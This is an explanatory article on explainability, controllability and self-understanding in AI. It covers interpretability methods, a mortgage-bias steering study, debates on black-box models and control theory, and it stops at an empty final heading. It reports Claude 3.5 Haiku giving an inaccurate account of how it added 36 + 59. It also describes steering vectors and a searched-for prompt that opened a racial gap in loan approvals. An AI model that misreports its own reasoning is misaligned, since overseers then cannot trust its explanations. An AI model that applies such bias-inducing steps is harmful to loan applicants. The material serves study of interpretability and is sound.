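# Explainability, Controllability and Self-Understanding in AI Decision-Making

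## How a language model reaches a decision, and how its workings are examined

Explainability, controllability and self-understanding are three properties that people look for in AI systems whose outputs decide something, such as who gets a loan. A system is explainable to the extent that people can find out why it produced a particular output. It is controllable to the extent that people can make it behave as they choose, and keep it behaving that way. Self-understanding, the least settled of the three ideas, is roughly a system's capacity to represent how it works and to report this correctly. A system can have one of these properties without the others. Much of the recent evidence comes from large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because anyone can ask such a model for its reasons in plain language, and researchers with access to its internals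 can then check the answer.

### One decision, step by step

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave invented mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 48 layers. Each application included a name, a credit score, an income, a location, a loan amount and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. The model had to answer with a single letter, A to approve or B to deny.

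Before the model computes anything, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each one an identifying number. The model then looks up each identifying number in its embedding table, a part of the model that training has shaped, which holds a long list of numbers for every token. These lists then pass through the layers in order. Every layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at the last token can come to reflect the credit score further up. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at one position. Each part reads the running list and adds its own output to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the list after layer ℓ is

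h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the list once attention has added its share. Researchers call this running list, or vector, the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and position is an activation, the model's internal state at that point. Because layers only ever add to the stream, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers wrote along the way. This is convenient for anyone who wants to look inside, since a researcher can ask what one component contributed, take that contribution out, or add something else.

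The model converts the final vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The surrounding program picks a token, usually at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every token except A and B, which makes "decision" easy to define. The model approves if the score for A exceeds the score for B, and the margin M = score(A) − score(B) measures how firmly. If the program draws at random instead of taking the higher score, the probability of approval is 1/(1 + e^(−M)), so a margin of 2 gives approval about 88 per cent of the time and a margin of 0 gives it 50 per cent of the time. This definition doesn't imply that the model deliberated. It is much harder to say when the decision was made if a model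 writes several paragraphs before its verdict, because it runs the computation hundreds of times and each run takes in the text so far.

A language model learns its weights, the stored numbers that define each layer, through training. In pretraining, engineers have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text (12 trillion tokens for Gemma-3) and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. This produces a model that continues text, which post-training then turns into an assistant. Post-training recipes differ. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) describes three successive stages for Olmo-3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers; direct preference optimisation, which pushes it towards the better of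 two answers; and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The mortgage task gives some idea of how much post-training can change a model's decisions. The version of Gemma with pretraining alone approved every application, whatever the credit score, probably because the letter A is more common than B in ordinary text. The post-trained version approved about 27 per cent, and approved more as credit scores rose.

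### A sum, and the model's account of it

Mortgage decisions have many inputs and no agreed right answer, so a correct account of one is hard to define. Adding two numbers is easier to check. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, computes 36 + 59.

In one method, researchers replaced the model's MLP neurons with a substitute built from 30 million features, each of which tends to become active for one recognisable property. They then drew a graph of how the features influenced one another to produce a given output. To find out what the arithmetic features respond to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active.

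For 36 + 59, the graph splits into two parallel paths. The first approximates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds another for a sum near 92. The second path computes only the last digit, but does so exactly. A feature for a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare the middle feature in this path to an entry in a lookup table, like the one-digit addition table many people memorize. The two paths then combine, and the model answers 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

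The lookup feature is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In academic citations to the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of volume 36, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. The same 6-and-9 feature becomes active and helps produce 1995. When the team replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the sum in the way its label suggests, rather than just being active at the same time.

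The team then asked the model for the sum in conversation, and afterwards asked it to explain briefly how it got the answer. It said it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but it does not appear in the graph. To check whether the model works differently in conversation than on a bare sum, the team traced the answer 95 again in the conversational version and found the same set of features.

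Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do them through gradual weight adjustments that reinforced whatever worked. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, offers this explanation only as a possibility. It is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. The architecture alone does not make the mistake unavoidable, because while the model writes its explanation, attention can reach back to earlier positions, including those where the addition took place. Whether training ever teaches a model to use that access to describe itself is a separate question.

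The evidence that the model did not carry is weaker than the contrast suggests. The graph describes the stand-in, which only approximates the original model, and the method's developers gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The original model could still carry in a step that the graph misses.

### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

Most evidence about how language models work internally comes from four simpler tools. Carrying in addition is a good test case for them, because researchers know exactly where carries occur in any sum.

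A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off a model's activations. To look for carries in addition, the researcher runs the model on many sums, records the activation at some layer, labels each with whether a carry occurred, and fits the classifier to the labels. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that the accuracy of such probes on three-digit addition began to climb around layer 14 and came close to 100 per cent by layer 19, where guessing would give 50. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether any later layer uses it. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. They found that probes could recover both the digit the model wrote and the correct digit from a single activation, even when the model got it wrong, so the correct digit could be present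 without deciding the output. A flexible enough probe may also work out the property from other cues, or fit noise. Researchers usually check for this by training the same probe on random labels and crediting only the accuracy above that baseline.

Ablation removes something and looks for damage. The target may be a whole component or a single direction w in the activations, in which case the edited activation is

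h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which is the old activation with everything along w subtracted. If performance on a task falls, and falls further than it does after the removal of a random component of the same size, then the model was relying on what the researcher took out. In the mortgage case, one could delete a direction that tracks credit score and see whether approvals stop following the score. Even a clear drop would not reveal what the deleted part was computing, and the deletion may have taken unrelated information with it. The absence of a drop is weaker still as evidence, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, models often hold redundant copies of the same information or have other pathways that can preserve the behaviour.

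Patching is a more specific test, in which the researcher copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. If an activation holds the carry, moving it from a sum with a carry into a sum without one should raise the next digit by one and leave everything else unchanged. When this works, it shows that the activation contains enough information to change the answer in that way. But the copy also transfers anything else in the activation that differs between the two runs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tried this on a Llama model. With pairs of sums chosen so that the swap would introduce or remove a carry, the carry seemed to appear at the last token in the middle layers. The same test failed completely on random pairs, in which the output no longer depended on the carry.

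Dalton ran probes and patches on the same model, Olmo-3-7B, with different results. Probes recovered carries about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and after full post-training. The patching tests used 64 pairs of sums in which a changed carry should alter only one digit of the answer. A technique that learns which part of the activation to swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of cases at the earlier checkpoint and 12.5 per cent at the later one. Replacing the activations outright, at the layer that had seemed most suitable, never produced it. Dalton leaves open the possibility that the model uses carries, since the information may be spread across many places, take a form that these methods cannot isolate, or lie somewhere the tests did not look. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) may help explain the result, because in its experiments each digit position had largely its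 own circuit and carries probably ran through separate mechanisms.

Steering leaves the existing activation in place and adds a vector to it while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

Here v is a direction that stands for some property and α sets the strength of the push. A common way to obtain v is to average the activations over two contrasting sets of inputs and subtract one average from the other. Tripathy and Buckmann built theirs from 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, one associated with Black Americans and the other with White Americans. Without intervention, the model approved the two groups at nearly the same rate, 27.13 and 27.27 per cent. They then added the difference vector, in the direction of the Black-associated group, to the model's activations for 32 approved applications with White-associated names. Between layers 18 and 24, at α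 = 40, this turned almost all of the approvals into denials. Vectors built from pairs of names within one group had much less effect, so the result does not come from just any change of name.

This establishes that the direction can move the decision. It does not establish that the direction plays a part when nobody is steering, and the equal approval rates suggest that it ordinarily plays very little. The strength of the push matters too. Since v is the average difference that a change of name makes, α = 40 pushes the activation forty times as far as a real name would, into states that no actual application is likely to produce. The authors have a partial reply to this. They used a second model to search for instructions that would open a gap between the groups with no tampering inside the network, and the best it found left approval rates of 37.6 per cent for White-associated names and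 10.0 per cent for Black-associated ones. None of the instructions mentioned race, although that one did tell the model to take names into account. (Steering also has a use in research on introspection, where experimenters add a vector for a known concept and ask the model whether it notices anything.)

### What the sum leaves open

None of these results shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation was accurate. Other models' activations contain information about carries, but none of these studies shows a model carrying the one the way a schoolchild does, and the paths that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku work differently. The case raises three questions with different answers.

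People can understand fairly well how the model computes 36 + 59, but this takes specialist tools and, by Anthropic's estimate, a few hours of work even for a short prompt. They can also change the computation in some cases. Swapping one group of features changed 1995 to 1998, but in Olmo-3 researchers could read the carry without being able to control it. When asked how it reached its answer, Haiku gave a wrong explanation, which doesn't settle whether some part of the network represents the procedure in a form the model can't put into words.

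## What it is to explain a decision

Anthropic's graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 and the model's own account, that it carried the one, are both proposed explanations of the answer 95. They differ in who can follow them and in whether they are true, and much confusion about explanation in AI comes from treating these two differences as one.

A system is transparent to the extent that people can inspect the rule or computation that turns its inputs into outputs. It is interpretable to the extent that people who inspect that computation can understand it. Explainability is broader than either, since it includes any way of finding out why a system produced an output. Gemma, the model in the mortgage study, is transparent because anyone can download its weights, but a person who read all twelve billion of them would learn almost nothing about why it refused a loan.

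Other authors define these terms differently. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model interpretable only if its designers have restricted its form so that people can follow it directly. She uses "explainable" for a practice she opposes, keeping a model nobody understands and building a second one to explain it. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability" for the effort to understand what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does, so the term applies to exactly the models that Rudin would call uninterpretable. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the terms by audience. He uses "explainability" for mostly nontechnical explanation for ordinary people, especially users and those affected by a decision, and "interpretability" for often very technical explanation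 for researchers who want to know how the system works.

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) was an early attempt to sort this out. It searched ten years of papers from conferences on machine learning, language processing, computer vision and cognitive science for words such as "explain" and "interpret", and looked at which words appeared nearby. Cognitive scientists used these words most, and used them in connection with participants and tasks. Language researchers tended to pair them with features and examples, and machine learning researchers with methods and algorithms. The search was crude (it would also have caught authors explaining their own results), but its findings fit the disagreement above.

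Doran and colleagues proposed four classes of system:

- An opaque system gives its user an output and no view of how it got there, either because the owner keeps the workings secret or because looking at them doesn't help.
- An interpretable system lets the user study how the mathematics leads from input to output, as with a regression whose weights one can compare.
- A comprehensible system produces words or pictures along with its output, and the user works out how they bear on the decision.
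- A truly explainable system, which they put forward as a goal, would do that reasoning itself and produce a finished line of argument.

Their example is a doctor, who gives patients a few high-level indicators from the tests and gives colleagues the technical reasoning from symptoms to diagnosis. A comprehensible system can also be opaque, as the doctor is to most patients. The scheme's weakness is that its last two classes don't require the words to be accurate. Haiku's account of carrying the one needs no further work from the user, so it comes close to meeting the requirements of the fourth class, even though it doesn't match the graph.

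### An explanation that fits every case and is false

An explanation is faithful if it states what caused the decision, and plausible if it sounds right to its reader. A reader can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but to judge faithfulness they need some access to the system, or at least the chance to test it on new inputs.

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with three yes-or-no features. An applicant gets 2 points for having no missed payments (P), 1 for low debt (D) and 1 for a steady job (J). The lender approves if

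2P + D + J ≥ 3.

This model is interpretable by design because the calculation that makes the decision also explains it. Anyone can see from the weights that an applicant with a missed payment gets at most 2 points, so nothing else can make up for the missed payment.

The lender then buys a replacement from a vendor who keeps the rule secret. The new model gives the same answer as the scorecard for all 1,000 applicants in the lender's records. In fact it weighs the features equally and approves anyone who has two of them:

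P + D + J ≥ 2.

| No missed payments | Low debt | Steady job | Applicants on record | Scorecard | Vendor's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 240 | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 150 | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 210 | approve | approve |
| yes | no | no | 140 | deny | deny |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | deny | **approve** |
| no | yes | no | 60 | deny | deny |
| no | no | yes | 120 | deny | deny |
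| no | no | no | 80 | deny | deny |

A woman with a missed payment, heavy debts and a steady job applies for a loan, and the vendor's model turns her down. The lender uses the old scorecard to explain the refusal and tells her that the missed payment ruled her out. This is a post-hoc explanation, since the scorecard had no part in the decision. The explanation is plausible, and the scorecard agrees with the vendor's model on every case anyone has seen. But the explanation is false, because she could have got the loan by paying down her debts, despite the missed payment.

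Three yes-or-no features allow only eight kinds of applicant, and a test on the missing kind would expose the error. But twenty such features allow more than a million kinds, and a thousand records can cover less than 0.1% of them.

Even testing a system on every possible input would not show how it computes its outputs, because two systems can give the same output for every input and compute it differently. When adding two numbers, for example, a child who carries the one and a model that combines a rough sum with an exact last digit can both get 95. This difference doesn't matter to the applicant, who only needs to know which changes would alter the outcome, but it matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to edit the model's internals. How faithful an explanation has to be therefore depends partly on what someone wants to do with it.

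Post-hoc explanations can be faithful, but common methods give little assurance that they are. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output, are a well-known example. Barez and colleagues report that different methods of this general kind can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's weights. An insensitive method would give much the same explanation for a different model, so it reveals little about the one being explained.

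### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment, people should stop trying to explain black boxes and use models that need no separate explanation. She starts from the premise that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because a second model that reproduced the black box exactly would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten.

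This doesn't quite follow, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. "Your missed payment counted against you" is true of the vendor's model but omits much of the model's rule. Doran and colleagues doubt that completeness is even desirable, since a doctor may reasonably simplify a complicated diagnosis for a patient. Rudin also needs the claim that outsiders can't tell which partial explanations are true. She gets this from her next premise, that a model may match the original's outputs while using entirely different features.

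Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. If so, race may have been standing in for effects of age and criminal history that a linear model cannot capture, and COMPAS may not use race beyond those correlations. ProPublica's inference was therefore unsafe, but COMPAS may still use race, and a tool that ignored race might still be unfair.

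She adds that explanations often omit the part that matters. In one of her examples, the saliency maps for classifying the same picture as a Siberian husky and as a transverse flute look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses them.

COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current offence. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but Rudin suspects many don't know it is missing. The tool also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake. With a short, visible rule, a judge could see what was left out and a defendant could check the entries.

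If black boxes were more accurate than interpretable models, these drawbacks might be worth accepting, so Rudin's argument depends heavily on her claim that they usually aren't. She limits the claim mainly to structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful. On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule model did about as well as COMPAS. The model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build a black box and explain it, and interpretable models performed just as well. In Rudin's own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms came within 1 per cent of each other on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from understanding the results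 and correcting the data.

She also offers a reason to expect this elsewhere. Call the set of all models that come close to the best achievable accuracy the Rashomon set. Because data are finite, many quite different models may fit them nearly equally well. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains something simple. Finding the simple model can still be hard. One of her formulations minimises

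(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model),

where λ = 0.01 means accepting one more error in every hundred cases to make the model one rule shorter. Exact solutions are computationally demanding, but for the Broward County data an algorithm found the best rule list in under a minute.

Rudin concludes from these premises that regulators might forbid a black box in certain high-stakes uses when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker rule would only require sellers to report how well interpretable models perform.

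Critics can question Rudin's claim that interpretable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones. The Rashomon argument is a conjecture about what large sets of models probably contain, as Rudin acknowledges, and her evidence comes mostly from tabular data. The COMPAS documentation also suggests that the tool would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the Broward County result shows that a simple rule can match a secret questionnaire, which is a much weaker finding than matching a large neural network. For images, Rudin cites a network that classifies birds by how closely parts of a photograph resemble parts of training examples. It is roughly as accurate as the networks it was built from, though harder to train.

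Scale is the more serious difficulty. Nobody has a scorecard for writing a contract or answering a medical question. Researchers have tried to make neural networks interpretable by design, for example by forcing most of the weights to zero during training, which produces much smaller circuits. But Barez and colleagues describe such training as unstable and hard to scale, and deployed systems still use conventional dense networks. (Concept bottleneck models, which route a decision through concepts that people chose beforehand, belong to the discussion of control.)

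That reply defends the use of language models only for tasks that need them. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage applications have only a handful of fields, and Rudin would expect a small, readable model to do as well on such data. A lender who used Gemma to assess these applications would have to explain a large network for no obvious gain.

### What researchers can recover from large models

For tasks that do need a large model, explaining its decisions requires analysing the trained network. By late 2026, researchers could recover a lot of the information it contains and some of the procedures it uses, and the gaps are fairly well documented.

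The standard way to find contents is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero.

Each column of D is a direction in the model's activations, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that make it active. In 2024 Anthropic used a dictionary of 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, about a hundred of which were active at any one time. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Chalmers reports that just under half of the entries seemed interpretable, that Claude did some of the interpreting, and that only a little over half of London's boroughs had their own entry.

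These dictionaries are less stable than their labels make them look. When researchers retrain the same autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features recur, according to Barez and colleagues, although common and clear-cut ones tend to. A feature can also fail to activate when it should. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has taken over part of its role. It is safer to treat the dictionary as one workable description of the activations than as an inventory of the model's concepts, and an inactive feature is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

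To find procedures, researchers look for circuits, which are groups of components that together produce a behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method behind the graph of 36 + 59, which replaces a model's MLPs with readable substitutes. When the substitutes replace all the MLPs in an 18-layer model, its top prediction matches the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the two match exactly on a single prompt by copying the original's attention patterns and correcting for the substitutes' errors. The resulting graph can therefore show how information flowed given where the model attended, but not why it attended there.

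Researchers usually test whether a proposed circuit is necessary and whether it is sufficient. Suppose the average approval margin over a set of approved mortgage applications is 2.0. If replacing the circuit's activations with values from other inputs lowers the margin to 0.4, the circuit's necessity score is 1 − 0.4/2.0 = 0.8. If replacing the activations outside the circuit instead leaves a margin of 1.4, its sufficiency score is 1.4/2.0 = 0.7. Barez and colleagues write that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

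These percentages measure different things, so combining them into a single figure for how much of a model people understand would be a mistake. The agreement on half of prompts applies to a stand-in for the whole model, while the 60 to 80 per cent applies to behaviours that researchers had already chosen to study, which are probably the more tractable ones. Most circuit methods also explain the choice of only one token. A refusal letter or a page of reasoning takes hundreds, and there is no good way yet to summarise the computation behind all of them. Training the substitutes for a model with 9 billion parameters can also take thousands of hours of GPU time.

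More effort doesn't always settle whether an explanation is complete. In 2023 researchers explained how networks trained on a single family of mathematical operations computed their answers. A year later a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a framework that covered both. The networks were simple and closely studied, and the earlier explanations had survived careful checking. Claims that something is missing from a large model need even more caution. "We found no circuit for deception" is informative only if we also know how much of the model the search covered.

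### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers argues that even if the features were stable and the circuits complete, an important kind of explanation would still be missing, because features mostly correspond to concepts, and people explain one another's actions by what they believe and want. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or a prohibition on it. Likewise, the same concepts could be active whether a model believes that members of some group are often denied loans or has this as a goal.

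Propositional attitudes are states such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a thought logger, a system that takes in the computational facts about a model (and, where necessary, its surroundings) and produces a running list of its propositional attitudes. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would link each entry to the earlier entries that led to it, which he thinks would help ordinary people most, or to the mechanisms that produced it, which would be more useful to scientists.

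To write such a log, someone has to decide what each internal state represents. Most philosophical theories of representation are based on the information a state carries (what it correlates with) or its use (what it causes the system to do), and many now combine the two. Existing tools suit these theories quite well, since probes measure information and interventions measure use. In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found that probes could read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they edited the activations to change a black piece to white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Together, these results are decent evidence that the network represents the position.

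But to train the probes, researchers had to choose those propositions in advance and know the true state of the board, which is easy in Othello but hard almost everywhere else. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts nobody chose in advance, but not whole propositions. Neither method yet has an established way to tell a goal from a belief. A model's written reasoning comes in complete sentences and sometimes includes goals, but Chalmers notes that it often doesn't match the computation, so it can't be relied on as a shortcut.

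Some object that AI systems have no minds and so have no beliefs to log. Chalmers responds by widening the notion of belief so that it doesn't require a mind. For example, it is useful to describe a thermostat as representing the current temperature and aiming at another one, whether or not it has a mind. Others may say that the algorithm already predicts everything the model does, so talk of goals adds nothing. Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic account will often predict better, but replies that people couldn't follow it and that it wouldn't tell them why the system acted. It is less clear whether the wider notion still gives the kind of "why" that people want from one another, since a person's reasons are interesting partly because the person has a mind. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

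## What it is to control a decision, and how control differs from explanation

Control is the ability to bring a system to a chosen behaviour and keep it there. It differs from explanation, because even a complete log of a model's beliefs and goals would not give readers a way to change them. Calling a system controllable conveys little without specifying who can control which behaviour, by what means and how reliably.

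Tripathy and Buckmann turned almost all of 32 mortgage approvals into denials by adding a vector to Gemma's activations. Anyone who holds the model's weights can do this, but an applicant can't, nor can a lender who rents a model over the internet and sees only its text. Many more people could have used the instruction that opened a gap between White-associated and Black-associated names, because it required access only to the prompt. Thirty-two cases are few for judging reliability, since even a perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of about 9 per cent.

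### What people mean by control

The ISO/IEC specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability as the property that allows a controller, meaning an authorised human or another external agent, to intervene in a system's functioning. The controller acts through control points, which are parts of the interface such as a switch or a function that receives commands. The system must represent its state well enough for the controller to act on it, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A system that can no longer receive or execute feasible instructions is out of control, whether the cause is an attack or a broken connection. By this definition, a loan system could be out of control even if all its decisions were correct.

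The displayed state need not explain anything and might be only "running", "paused" or "confidence below threshold". ISO/IEC notes that controllability can be important where the underlying technique cannot provide full explainability.

Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable AI*, develop that remark into a programme. They assume that no AI system deserves trust, and that companies under competitive pressure won't give up powerful models for explainable ones. They argue that people need a way to detect malfunction and regain control, and they treat explainability as one optional tool for doing so. Other tools are sanity checks (an alarm when a system diagnoses testicular cancer in a biological woman), a second model trained on different data to set plausible bounds, hand-written rules that overrule the output, and fail-safes that reset or shut down the system when certain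 events occur. They would not give up ten percentage points of accuracy in cancer detection to get an explanation, and they point out that human drivers often can't explain their mistakes either.

Rudin would dispute the trade-off that this example assumes, at least for data in tables. The programme itself also has a gap, because sanity checks only catch errors that someone thought to check for. The secret loan rule in the earlier example approves applicants with a missed payment if they have low debt and a steady job. None of its outputs look absurd, but someone who could read the rule would notice the difference at once.

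The literature on "meaningful human control" makes understanding part of control. The phrase comes from debates over autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later gave it a theoretical basis. Their account draws on a theory of moral responsibility which requires that the mechanism behind an action respond to reasons for and against it, and that the agent own that mechanism. Liu and Xu describe meaningful control as the unity of human understanding, effective intervention and traceable responsibility. They would let AI handle data entry alone, require supervision when it moderates content, and leave the final decision to a person when it controls a surgical robot. They report that the term has no universally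 accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

The idea does identify a real failure. Suppose ten loan officers have to confirm 50,000 automated refusals in an eight-hour day, which gives each officer under six seconds per case. They have the authority to overrule the system and a working button for doing so, but they can't give informed approval in that time.

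*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of people's goals rather than the machine. People are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and achieve them reliably. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because the win was not reliable, and nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens without anyone's help. By the same test, a lender who wanted every application approved would not have controlled Gemma before post-training, even though the lender would have got that result, because the model approved every application anyway.

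Chin and colleagues list four things that control requires:

- the ability to set goals and to revise them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the plan;
- sufficient alignment between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

The ten loan officers lack requisite variety. On this account, control is also relative to a person or group and to a level. A bank may control its lending model while its customers lose control over whether they can buy a house. People can also lose control because of AI without the AI gaining any. For example, a flood of fake evidence produced with AI could leave a court unable to do its work.

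These accounts differ over whether explanation is part of control, but much of the disagreement is about what the control is for. Stopping a system requires a working switch and some sign that something is wrong, but a person probably needs to understand a good deal more to take moral responsibility for its decisions.

### An exact version of the distinction

Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, separates the ability to read a system from the ability to move it. Its simplest models have the form

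x′ = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx.

Here x is the system's state, a list of n numbers, and x′ is how fast the state is changing. The operator chooses the input u and sees only the output y. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the input affects the state, and C how the output depends on the state.

The system is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. This holds exactly when the matrix

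[B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, which means that the input, directly or by way of the system's own dynamics, reaches every direction in which the state can vary. The system is observable if a record of inputs and outputs is enough to work out the state. This holds exactly when the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked into one matrix, have rank n.

Take a system with two state variables that decay at different rates, so that A = diag(−1, −2). Let the input push only the first variable, B = (1, 0), and let the output be the sum of the two, C = (1, 1). Written out,

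x₁′ = −x₁ + u,  x₂′ = −2x₂,  y = x₁ + x₂.

The controllability matrix has columns B = (1, 0) and AB = (−1, 0), so its rank is 1 and the system is not controllable. x₂ decays whatever the operator does. The observability matrix has rows C = (1, 1) and CA = (−1, −2). Its determinant is −1, so its rank is 2 and the system is observable. Adding y and y′ gives x₂ = u − y − y′, so the operator can calculate the hidden variable exactly, even though they can't influence it.

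Now suppose the input affects both variables, B = (1, 1), and the output shows only the first, C = (1, 0). Then AB = (−1, −2), so the controllability matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (1, −2) and rank 2. One input can bring both variables to any values because they decay at different rates; if the rates were equal, it could not. The second variable never affects the output, so CA = (−1, 0), and the observability matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and rank 1. An operator could drive the system to any target if they knew its starting state, but they could not work out that state by watching the output.

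The examples prove that neither property implies the other, but they do not carry over to AI in every respect. An engineer who applies these tests already knows A, B and C and understands what they do, so only the current state is hidden. Researchers can read every activation in an open language model, which makes its state trivially observable, but they lack the engineer's understanding of how the system works, so they have transparency without an explanation.

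Mathematical controllability is also weaker than what people want from AI, because it means only that the system can reach a state, not that it can stay there. In the second example, holding the state still requires u = x₁ and u = 2x₂, so the operator can hold only states in which x₁ is twice x₂, and the system can only pass through the others. The rank tests also give a yes-or-no answer for a linear system with a single operator, whereas a language model is nonlinear, its users mostly care about its behaviour rather than its internal state, and different people control different inputs.

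Even so, explanation and control occur in every combination in practice, and which of them someone has often depends on who they are. Anyone can understand Rudin's three-rule model for predicting arrests in Broward County, and a court that used it could change an age limit. A defendant of 19 can understand it too but can't change his age. The instruction about names given to Gemma offered control without explanation, since changing its wording moved approval rates a long way though no one knew how the network produced the gap. A defendant scored by COMPAS has neither an explanation nor control, apart from the chance to get a mistyped entry corrected.

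### Knowing where a fact is, and changing it

Researchers who study language models once hoped that a good enough explanation of a model would let them control it. If they could find where a model stores a fact, they would know where to edit it. In 2022, a method called causal tracing seemed to make this possible. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", scrambles the numbers that represent the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restores the original activations one place at a time. If restoring a place brings back "Seattle", that place presumably stores the fact. These places tended to be MLP layers in the middle of the network, and an editing method that changed the weights there worked well.

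*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing a fact to a layer shows where to edit it. For each fact, the team compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit at that layer replaced the fact. The two were essentially unrelated. The best layers to edit were much the same for every fact, wherever tracing placed it. The team then tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or amplifying it. Tracing helped to predict success in only one variant, and even there the choice of layer predicted it far better.

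A plausible reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what another layer added. Someone can then override information from many places, including the one where it normally enters.

Localisation can still be useful despite this result. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguished the components that look up a fact from those that pass it on to the output. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question, and the original fact was harder to restore by further training. The two papers are compatible because edits in many places can change the answer to one question, but what the edited part does seems to matter more when the change has to last. The 2022 tracing method did not separate the lookup from its later effects.

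### Steering against plain prompting

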